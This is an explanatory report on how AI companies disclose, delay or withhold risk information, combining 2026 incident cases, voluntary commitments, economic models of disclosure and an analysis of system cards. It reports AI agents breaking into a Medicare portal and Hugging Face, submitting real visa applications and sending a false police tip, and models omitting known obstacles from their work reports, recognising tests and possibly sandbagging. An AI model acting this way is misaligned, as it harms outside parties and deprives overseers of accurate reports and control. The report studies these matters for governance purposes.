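# How AI companies disclose, delay or withhold information about risk

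## What AI companies can disclose, and to whom

In June 2026 an experimental model that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learnt of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

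Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of this knowledge. They run the tests, keep the logs and employ the people who can interpret them, so a regulator or a hacked agency may learn of a problem only when the developer decides to disclose it. Several governments have begun to write reporting duties into law, but Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits.

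### Three kinds of risk information

The most familiar kind of risk information comes from tests before release. A developer, sometimes with outside experts, checks whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, exploit software flaws or copy itself. It publishes the results in a *system card*, a report on the model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards, which some companies call a model card. The testing follows the developer's *safety framework*, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them.

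Developers also know things about models that only their own staff and systems use, such as the Medicare model. OpenAI's statement, reproduced at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), describes it as an internal model that the company never meant to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. The custom of publishing a card at launch would not have covered it, since it was never launched. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, notes that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer.

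Companies can also disclose *incidents*, which are events in which an AI system caused harm or went beyond what its operator had authorised, in testing or in use. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a mild one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026.

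Official definitions can be narrower, so two honest counts of incidents can differ considerably. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on a "super intelligence control incident". According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the term covers significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. If an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, and the event is not primarily a control incident even if the damage is the same. They separately define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

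*Misalignment* is model behaviour that departs from the goals, instructions or limits its developer set. It can cause an incident, but incidents also happen without it, as when a person uses an obedient model to commit fraud. The term has moved from research papers into corporate statements. An OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro that the company found the Medicare activity while looking for misaligned behaviour in its models (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

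### Four audiences

AI companies inform the public through system cards, safety frameworks and blog posts. The advantage of these documents is that anyone can read them, which is also the reason companies give for leaving information out.

Companies can disclose more to regulators and other government bodies, through two channels. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority. A company can share a lot of information without filing any incident reports.

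Under securities law, disclosure to investors depends on whether information is *material*, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know it. A frightening test result may or may not qualify. The question gained practical importance in October 2026, when Anthropic filed the registration papers for a planned share offering.

Third parties affected by an incident, whether organisations or people, need less theory and more detail than other audiences, including which server and flaw were involved and what the model took. They also need it sooner than anyone else, because they may still have a vulnerability to fix. Their wishes can limit what companies tell other audiences. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI's global affairs chief Chris Lehane said the company lets affected organisations decide whether to be named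 publicly in findings from its continuing review of past activity. If they decline, it publishes a general account.

The claim that a company "disclosed" an incident means little unless it specifies who was told. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified European Union authorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a US technology firm, in July 2026. It also reports that California officials considered the event below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. According to GovAI, the public learnt of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers and the companies their agents had breached.

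### The promises of 2023 and 2024

System cards and safety frameworks became the industry's normal practice largely through two rounds of voluntary promises.

In July 2023, several leading developers agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release. Each report was to include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The companies also promised to work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. The commitments were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

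The reporting promise was loosely worded. It applied only to models more powerful overall than the current frontier, which at the time meant GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. Read literally, it did not require companies to report on a model that only equalled its best rival. Companies had to publish dangerous-capability evaluations only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and they decided for themselves what was responsible. The text also set no deadline. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called it an apparent violation, and Google could reply that the report was "forthcoming".

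Safety frameworks have a separate origin. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that officials encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the international summit Britain hosted in November 2023. At that summit, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

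A second round of commitments followed in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed up, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025. The signatories each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what the company would do when a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

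Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), companies must be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they cannot publish with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they are headquartered, "as appropriate". They must also explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their risks.

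Neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House commitments require a company to report a particular incident to anyone by a deadline. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", which includes unreleased models, but the White House promise of a report applied only to public releases. This partly explains why, by 2026, companies had a standard format for launch-day reports but were still improvising when an unreleased model broke into someone's server.

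### The security argument for secrecy

Both sets of promises left room for secrecy, partly for good reason. A complete account of a dangerous-capability test may contain a working attack. A notice about a break-in describes a weakness in someone's system, and publishing it before the owner has fixed the weakness makes another break-in more likely. Security specialists usually tell the exposed party first. In IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, recommended much the same for rogue agents, saying that protecting customers may mean telling the software's users about a problem before making it public. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and that laypeople could not interpret them.

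Information too dangerous to publish can still go to a regulator or to a third-party auditor, a body outside the company's control that examines its systems or claims. Brundage and colleagues propose that the public receive a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read it on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies already share confidential records with financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their networks.

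Confidential disclosure depends on a trustworthy recipient. Developers currently grant deep access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. The Seoul wording names "home governments" as recipients, which for an American company means the US government, so Australia could not have relied on that clause for news of a break-in to its own portal. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Australian government has since announced a plan to require rapid incident notification by law, though thresholds and penalties remain undecided.

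Companies also have a legal reason to withhold information, which can be mistaken for a security reason. A candid incident report lists what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that this information would also be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Fear of a lawsuit may be understandable, but it does nothing to protect the public from attackers.

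### Five kinds of conduct

An AI company's silence about risk can involve different kinds of conduct, and each kind requires different evidence to establish. Critics tend to call every such silence a cover-up.

*Justified confidentiality* means withholding a detail because releasing it would do more harm than good. The company should be able to name the harm and someone competent outside the company who received the detail. If it cites only "security" and no such person received the detail, it has given little evidence that the confidentiality is justified.

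*Delay* here means disclosure lag, the time between a company learning of a risk or incident and telling a given audience. The date the company learned is usually the harder one to establish. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October, so most of the two months that the police complained about had passed before the company knew. In the Medicare case, documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, at least four weeks before the company disclosed it. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

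Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, examined 59 publicly reported cases of AI agents taking harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew. This figure is measured from the agent's first action, so it does not separate delays in detection from delays in disclosure.

*Selective disclosure* is publishing favourable or general information while leaving out specific unfavourable findings. Showing it requires comparing the published account with what the company knew on the day it was published. Manifold found that only 24% of its cases included a full root cause, and only 12% the exact model and version. These omissions alone don't show selective disclosure, because a company may never have found the root cause.

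OpenAI's statements on Medicare differed between audiences and over time. Its email of 10 September told the Australian agency that the model had made the server carry out instructions and had created a small test file there. When the story broke two weeks later, the public heard less than OpenAI had already told the agency. The spokesperson's description of the accessed information, in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, mentioned aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI may have been selective, or simply cautious while investigators were at work. The email also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, yet OpenAI's later public statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. That could be a correction after further investigation, but outsiders can't tell without knowing when OpenAI made the discovery.

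*Concealment* is a serious charge. It means knowingly withholding risk information that the company had a duty or had promised to disclose, or making statements that hide it. An accuser has to identify the duty or promise, prove that the company had the information at the time, and show that it stayed silent or made a misleading statement. Voluntary promises count, so their exact wording matters. Most accusations fail on the second point, which can be proved with dated test logs, internal messages or sworn testimony, but not with a later embarrassment. Google's missing model card is closer to delay, because Google acknowledged that it had run tests and that a report was still to come.

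Requiring proof that a company knew about a risk inadvertently rewards *strategic ignorance*, the choice not to test or record something so that there is nothing to disclose. Evidence of strategic ignorance comes from decisions, such as a cancelled test or an instruction to keep no notes.

*Obstruction* means stopping others from finding or publishing risk information, for instance by gagging staff or blocking an inquiry. The evidence for it is the act itself, such as a contract clause, a threat or a refused request. A company can obstruct an inquiry without knowing what the inquiry would have found.

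### Three grades of evidence

Public claims about this conduct vary widely in how well they are proven. The strongest are *admitted or documented*. For example, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "our response here was not good enough," The Straits Times reported, and the government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on the matter. An admission establishes only what the speaker concedes, and Kwon did not concede that OpenAI had meant to hide anything.

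Claims *reported from unnamed sources and denied* rank one step lower. Readers cannot judge what an unnamed source saw or whether they hold a grudge, and the company has its own interest in denying the claim. A report is more credible if several people confirm it independently or the journalists have seen documents, and a denial is more credible if it disputes the specific claim rather than the report's general tone. A company's refusal to comment does not prove or disprove the claim.

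Claims are *alleged only* when a critic, rival or litigant makes them and no document or witness yet supports them. The claims in a lawsuit's opening complaint, however detailed, get this grade until evidence supports them. One episode can include claims with different grades. For example, the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card is documented. Nolan and Kahn also reported a concern that Google was putting speed ahead of transparency, but that is an inference about motive, and nobody had produced an internal record to support it.

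## Why a company discloses or stays silent

Evidence of a company's motive seldom comes to light, and nobody produced any in the Gemini case. Economists instead assume a firm that cares only about profit and work out when it would publish bad news about its own product. The oldest answer, from the early 1980s, is that it would almost always do so, because buyers will assume the worst of a firm that keeps quiet.

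### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. In a simplified example, many firms sell products with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its score and can prove it at no cost. It can stay silent, but it can't lie. Buyers can't see the scores, but a product is worth exactly its score to them.

If every firm kept quiet, buyers would value each product at the average, 50. A firm with a score of 90 would lose 40 points of value by staying silent, so it publishes, and so does every other firm above 50. Buyers can then infer that a silent firm scores between 0 and 50, so they value its product at 25. This gives the firms between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. The value of a silent firm's product falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only the firm at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this *unravelling*.

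Disclosure works this way only if buyers notice the silence, know that the firm has a result and assume the worst about it, and if the firm can prove the result at no cost. If these conditions held in practice, governments would hardly need disclosure laws. Later economists relaxed them one at a time and found that fairly small changes leave many firms silent.

### When publishing costs something

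Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, added a cost of disclosure in 1983. Call it c and measure it in the same points as the scores. A firm with score s ends up with s − c if it publishes. Suppose all firms below some threshold t stay silent. Their scores run evenly from 0 to t, so buyers value a silent firm's product at t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

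If proving its score costs a firm 10 points, every firm scoring below 20, the lowest fifth, stays silent. Buyers value these firms' products at 10, which is correct on average, but they can't tell a firm scoring 19 from one scoring 1. The firm scoring 19 would gain 9 points by proving its score, which is less than the cost. If the cost is 50, no firm publishes anything.

### When there may be no result to publish

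Ronald Dye (1985), followed by Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988), kept disclosure free but dropped the assumption that every firm has something to disclose. Say that a firm has a test result with probability p, and that outsiders can't tell whether it has one. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The silent firms are now a mixture. A share 1 − p of all firms has no result, and their products are worth 1/2 on average. A share pt has a result below the threshold and is hiding it, and those products are worth t/2 on average. Buyers value silence at the average of the whole mixture, and the firm at the threshold is again indifferent between proving its score and accepting that average:

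t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting terms gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0,

whose positive solution is t = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p. The table turns this into numbers on the 100-point scale.

| Firms that have a test result | Those scoring below this stay silent | Silent firms, as a share of all firms | Silent firms that are hiding a result |
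|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

Firms with bad results can hide among firms that haven't tested. When only half of all firms have tested, buyers treat a silent firm that scored 0 as if it had scored 41, because most silent firms have nothing to publish and buyers can't treat them all as the worst. Hiding gets harder as more firms test, but only slowly. Even when 99% of firms have a result, the worst 9% of those can still stay silent.

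### Choosing not to test

So far p has been fixed, but in practice a firm affects it by deciding whether to test. A duty to disclose usually covers only what a firm knows, so a firm that avoids testing can comply while disclosing little. This creates an economic incentive for strategic ignorance, in which a firm avoids learning what it would have to disclose.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how harmful their product is. For example, on the 100-point scale, suppose half of all firms have a result and silence is legal. A firm that tests can publish any score above 41 and otherwise stay silent and pass for untested. It has a 59% chance of scoring above 41, and those scores exceed 41 by 29 points on average, so the test is worth about 17 points to the firm.

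Suppose the law requires firms to publish whatever they know, and firms obey. Buyers then infer that a silent firm has not tested, and value its product at 50. If a firm tests, buyers value its product at its actual score, which also averages 50. On average the firm gains nothing by testing, so it will not test if testing costs anything.

In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a firm with a duty to disclose still gains something from testing, because knowing the harm lets it set a more profitable price. It gains less than it would if it could stay silent, so fewer firms test. Shavell had noted this weaker incentive in 1994, and in 1985 Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite had studied the case where testing is free. Polinsky and Shavell added that voluntary disclosure can leave the public better off. Firms test more when they can hide bad results, so they find and publish more good ones.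 The benefit may outweigh the harm from the bad results they hide, though for some values in the model mandatory disclosure is better.

That trade seems poor for dangerous-capability tests. When a drug company hides a mediocre result, some patients make a worse choice than they could have. But the main purpose of testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon is to catch the rare bad result, and a regime that produces many reassuring results but suppresses the bad one defeats most of that purpose.

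Polinsky and Shavell add that their duty to disclose works only if the state can find out, at least sometimes, whether a firm holds the information. They also note that if firms start out with differing suspicions about their own products, buyers should treat a decision not to test as a bad sign. The second point applies to an AI developer that skips a test its own engineers asked for, although outsiders would need to know that the engineers had asked.

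The obvious remedy is to make firms test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a disclosure duty would do no damage if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but actual rules are cruder. US bicycle makers have to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test against a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to check whether the smoke is toxic. A regulator writing test rules for AI models would face the same problem, and AI models change much faster than bicycles or mattresses.

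Liability changes the model's results only in some forms. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take proper care. Firms in the model therefore take proper care and never pay, so the results stay the same. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, even if it was careful. Buyers then stop caring about the risk because they know they will be compensated, so it no longer matters whether disclosure is mandatory. The firm includes the expected cost of the harm in its price. This assumes that the firm can pay, which is reasonable for a faulty toaster but not for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

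### Whether people punish silence

This reasoning assumes that the audience is suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in a laboratory game. A sender chose whether to reveal private information, and a receiver then guessed the information from what the sender had or hadn't revealed. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be more lenient, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

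A little trust in silent firms is enough to stop the unravelling, even when disclosure is free and every firm has a result. Suppose buyers treat silence as worth 30 points. Every firm below 30 then stays silent. These firms average 15, so buyers overvalue them by an average of 15 points. Unlike buyers in Verrecchia's and Dye's models, who value silent firms correctly on average, these buyers make an error that benefits the firms with the worst products.

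Players in a laboratory can get feedback within minutes on what the sender was hiding, but the public may not find out what an AI developer knew at launch until months later, if ever. People therefore have little chance to learn how suspicious to be when a report is missing.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared compulsory and voluntary disclosure of the same information in a real market, using inspection records and sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and within weeks the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades. From January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card after its next inspection, showing an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the score itself if it was below 70.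 Each city in the county could choose whether to adopt the display rule. In cities that had not adopted it, inspectors still issued the card, but the owner decided whether to put it in the window.

Before the grade cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no measurable effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and by about 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by 1% at C-grade ones. Customers therefore did care about hygiene when they could see the grade. Where display was voluntary, revenue at A-grade restaurants rose by only 3.3%, and the effects of an A, a B, a C and a missing card did not differ significantly.

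Diners did not penalize restaurants that displayed no grade card. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners assumed these restaurants were still waiting for an inspection, because the press had reported that the cards were compulsory without explaining that many cities left the choice to the owner. This explanation fits Dye's model, since a B-grade restaurant could withhold its card and be mistaken for one that had not yet been inspected.

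Restaurant hygiene scores rose almost as much under voluntary display (3.25 points) as under compulsory display (4.40 points). Jin and Leslie don't take this as support for unravelling, because owners in the voluntary cities may have been cleaning up ahead of a rule they expected. They also found a spike in scores at exactly 90, most plausibly because inspectors were overlooking a violation to lift a restaurant into the A band. Those inspectors worked for the county and had no stake in the restaurant, whereas an AI developer's own staff grade many of its safety tests, and a result just over a threshold can delay their company's launch.

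The study is best known for another finding, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, but later research has weakened the evidence for it. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced and then receded. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect". In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion by comparison with the rest of California, but conceded that the decline was insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which are the ones relevant to how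 people interpret silence.

Good firms sometimes stay silent too. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of a voluntary restaurant grading scheme, found that the weaker A-grade restaurants and the stronger B-grade ones displayed their grades, while the best A-grade restaurants often did not. It attributes this to *countersignalling*, in which a firm with an excellent reputation shows confidence by not trying to prove its quality. A well-known AI developer might do the same, and a buyer could not tell from the missing report alone whether the developer was confident or embarrassed.

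### What AI developers stand to lose and gain

For an AI developer, the cost c has several parts. Plaintiffs and attackers could use a frank report, and rivals can learn from a detailed capability result what a training method achieves. Disclosure can also bring bad press. A developer that looks hard for alarming behaviour and publishes what it finds gives journalists a story about its own product, while a rival that never looked has no such findings for them to report.

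Verrecchia's formula treats c as the same for every firm. This assumption fits AI worst, because liability and bad press grow with the severity of the finding. Suppose that publishing costs 20 points for a firm with a score of 0, and that the cost falls evenly to zero at a score of 100. The average cost is still 10 points, but every firm below about 29 now stays silent, instead of every firm below 20. The additional silent firms have poor results, which are the ones outsiders most need.

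These costs also fall on different people. If an attacker uses a published weakness, much of the damage falls on people outside the company, so a company that considers only its own losses might publish too much. A lawsuit moves money from the company to somebody it harmed, so it is not a loss to society as a whole or a reason for society to want silence. A policy that lowers c should therefore target particular costs. Confidential reporting to an auditor reduces the risk from attackers and rivals but does much less to reduce liability, unless the law also limits how a plaintiff can use the report.

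Dye's model fits AI better, though in one respect the real situation is worse than the one Dye describes. County inspectors in Los Angeles examined every restaurant on the same scale, whereas an AI developer chooses its own tests and decides how hard to push the AI system. When the developer publishes nothing about, say, a system's ability to evade oversight, outsiders can't tell whether nobody tested for it, the system did badly, or a weak test found nothing and the company thought the result not worth publishing. A published pass is also hard to interpret, because the system card reads the same whether the system is safe or the test was easy.

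Silence is also too common to attract much suspicion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Unmitigated?* that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks. They caution that a company may recognise and manage a risk without disclosing it, for instance to keep a competitive advantage.

Once a developer has publicly committed to testing every major model for a given danger, outsiders can put p close to 1 and have little reason to think a missing result means the test was never run. The developer can still delay publication, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The unravelling argument doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a firm either publishes or doesn't. A developer can collect revenue from a launch before it publishes the model card, and by then many customers will have made their choice.

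The models differ most from the AI case in who bears the harm. They assume that buyers do, and so pay less for a product they suspect, but much of the risk from AI falls on people who never bought anything. Suppose buyers mark a product down for only a quarter of the danger it poses, because the rest falls on others. The gain from proving a good score also shrinks to a quarter, and the threshold below which firms stay silent rises from 2c to 8c. With a disclosure cost of 10 points, every firm scoring below 80 stays silent. Unravelling doesn't begin at all if the audience is unaware that there is anything to disclose, as the Australian government was during the Medicare breach.

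Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm can prove what it has found about its product's risks, for example by having a reputable independent body vouch for it. Few safety claims about AI have such backing. Without it, a careful developer has trouble profiting from its care, because a careless one can publish similar claims.

Some developers should still gain from candour, as the A-grade restaurants did. The same reasoning applies to a company whose customers would lose heavily from a failure, such as hospitals, banks or defence ministries. A company with strong test results may also want disclosure rules for everyone, because they expose weaker rivals and do it little harm. A developer that regularly reports its own embarrassing findings gives people some reason to believe it has found nothing when it reports nothing. And if a finding is likely to leak, withholding it only delays the news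 briefly and risks an accusation of concealment on top of the original problem.

Companies earn these rewards for candour about matters their audience already knows to ask about. A company can be open about one hazard and quiet about another. Among the publicly listed general-purpose AI developers that Saeri and colleagues examined, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment. This group excludes several leading developers because they had no publicly traded shares.

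## What pre-release reports contain and leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers outside that group, publish much more about misalignment than a one-line acknowledgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has about 50 pages on whether the model obeys restrictions and is honest with users, and on how well OpenAI could catch it misbehaving by reading its reasoning. Other chapters cover dangerous capabilities, false statements, health advice and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research contributed evaluations. The system card has less than a page on OpenAI's internal use of the model, the setting in which the Medicare breach happened.

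### From a test to a published sentence

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the more economical GPT-6.2 Sol. In the overview, OpenAI wrote that both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, a model might be unable to open a file it needs, finish the job without it and tell the user that all went well. OpenAI made several decisions before publishing this finding, and each could have removed it or made it vaguer.

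OpenAI found the habit because it tested for it. The September card lists two tests of deception towards users, one on coding and one with a broken search tool. The November card has a section headed "Blocker Deception", a name not used for any of the September alignment tests. OpenAI had a reason to look harder at this behaviour, as it had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well that model stayed within its authorisation and how it told users about its work.

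When a developer skips a test, its card usually doesn't mention it, so only readers who know the field will notice the omission. For example, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year, notes that xAI's dangerous-capability evaluations had no data on AI research and development.

Testers also decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. To measure a dangerous capability properly, they may need to give the model good tools and many attempts. Measuring a habit, such as leaving obstacles out of reports on its work, is hard for a different reason, because the model has to behave as it would with a customer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a test may report its work more honestly than it would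 in ordinary use, so the true rate of omissions could be higher than the measured rate.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi went through OpenAI's overview line by line and argued that tests like those it describes will become more misleading with each new model, so an unchanged score should be read as a decline. The worry is reasonable, but signs that a model knows it is being tested don't show how much that knowledge changed any one result. He also noted that scores on some of the biology tests had fallen slightly. A drop like that could mean that the model was less capable, or that it was *sandbagging*, deliberately doing worse than it can.

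OpenAI then uses its safety framework to assign risk levels, such as High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two, while Sol fell short of High on self-improvement. Each level summarises many test scores, and people can disagree about which level is right. thezvi doubted that the models deserved Critical for biology, but he wasn't confident. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews these judgements.

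Leaving out obstacles falls under none of the three tracked categories, so no capability threshold applied to this finding. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 over a similar problem, which shows that a company can stop a launch even when no threshold applies. But management made that decision, and outsiders had no published threshold to check it against.

Outsiders see least of the drafting and legal review. Companies rarely publish earlier drafts or their lawyers' comments, so a claim that lawyers softened a particular sentence is usually a guess. Readers can still compare the wording in different places. The section heading contains the word "deception", while the overview has "omit known obstacles". "More likely" also gives no rate. It could describe a rise from 1% to 2% of tasks or one from 20% to 40%, which would matter much more to a customer. And since OpenAI made the comparison with GPT-6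 Astra, readers can't tell from the sentence whether the new models do better than GPT-6.1, which OpenAI had judged not good enough.

Most customers will read the announcement but not the card. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with professional work and puts safety and alignment second from last, just before pricing. But OpenAI reported the unfavourable result in the card's overview, along with a decline in the models' resistance to jailbreaks. thezvi, often a harsh critic of the company, credited it for reporting that decline plainly.

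The card came out on launch day, as the voluntary promises had led people to expect. Customers could read it before they relied on the models, but outside researchers had no time to check it before release. OpenAI's staff had already been using the models. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before rather than after broad internal use.

### Late and missing reports

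In 2025 several companies published their reports only after launch. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool early that year and published the system card weeks later, as Nolan and Kahn reported. Google said on 2 April that the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming" and published it in the middle of April, about three weeks after the model's launch. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the model an experimental release.

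The "experimental" label is a weak excuse, because Google was promoting the model as its most capable yet and the public could use it. Google also did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government testers, although it had promised in Seoul to explain what part outsiders play in its risk assessments. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Nolan and Kahn that such failures were "particularly disappointing" because the companies had made the promises voluntarily.

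OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This refusal is easier to justify under the White House promise than Google's delay, because the promise left out models below the frontier. However, each developer decides which of its models count as frontier models. A less advanced model can also reach many people, and the promise did not help anyone who wanted to know how GPT-4.1 behaved.

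Meta published a safety report with Llama 4 in April 2025, and critics complained that it was short and lacked detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) supports the complaint. It gave Llama 4 one point out of five for disclosures about risk and none for disclosures about the safeguards built into the model. Gemini 2.5 did little better, with one point for risk and two for safeguards.

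xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and billed it as the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly have used OpenAI's explanation. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI on safety, said publicly that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Its model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after launch. If Hendrycks was right, xAI had at least some results in hand while customers were using the model without them. That makes it a case of disclosure lag. Nothing public shows that xAI meant to keep the results back for good.

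These companies now publish more. OpenAI collects its cards on a public website, and the GPT-6.2 card has a change log for later edits. That card also covers Sol, an everyday model like GPT-4.1, which had no card. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, and Meta's framework now has more detail on how it identifies risks. The institute's reviewers criticized xAI for publishing risk thresholds but no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release. Some of this improvement may be due to laws in California and the European Union that now require some disclosures that used to be voluntary.

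### What safety frameworks commit a company to

A system card reports results, and a company's safety framework is supposed to set out in advance what the company will do about them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, with quotations and reasons to support it.

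Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also took the best score that any of the 12 companies got on each criterion and combined them into an imaginary company, which scored 54%. They concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the field's youth is a weaker excuse for scoring below 54%, since everything counted in that score is already in writing at a real AI company.

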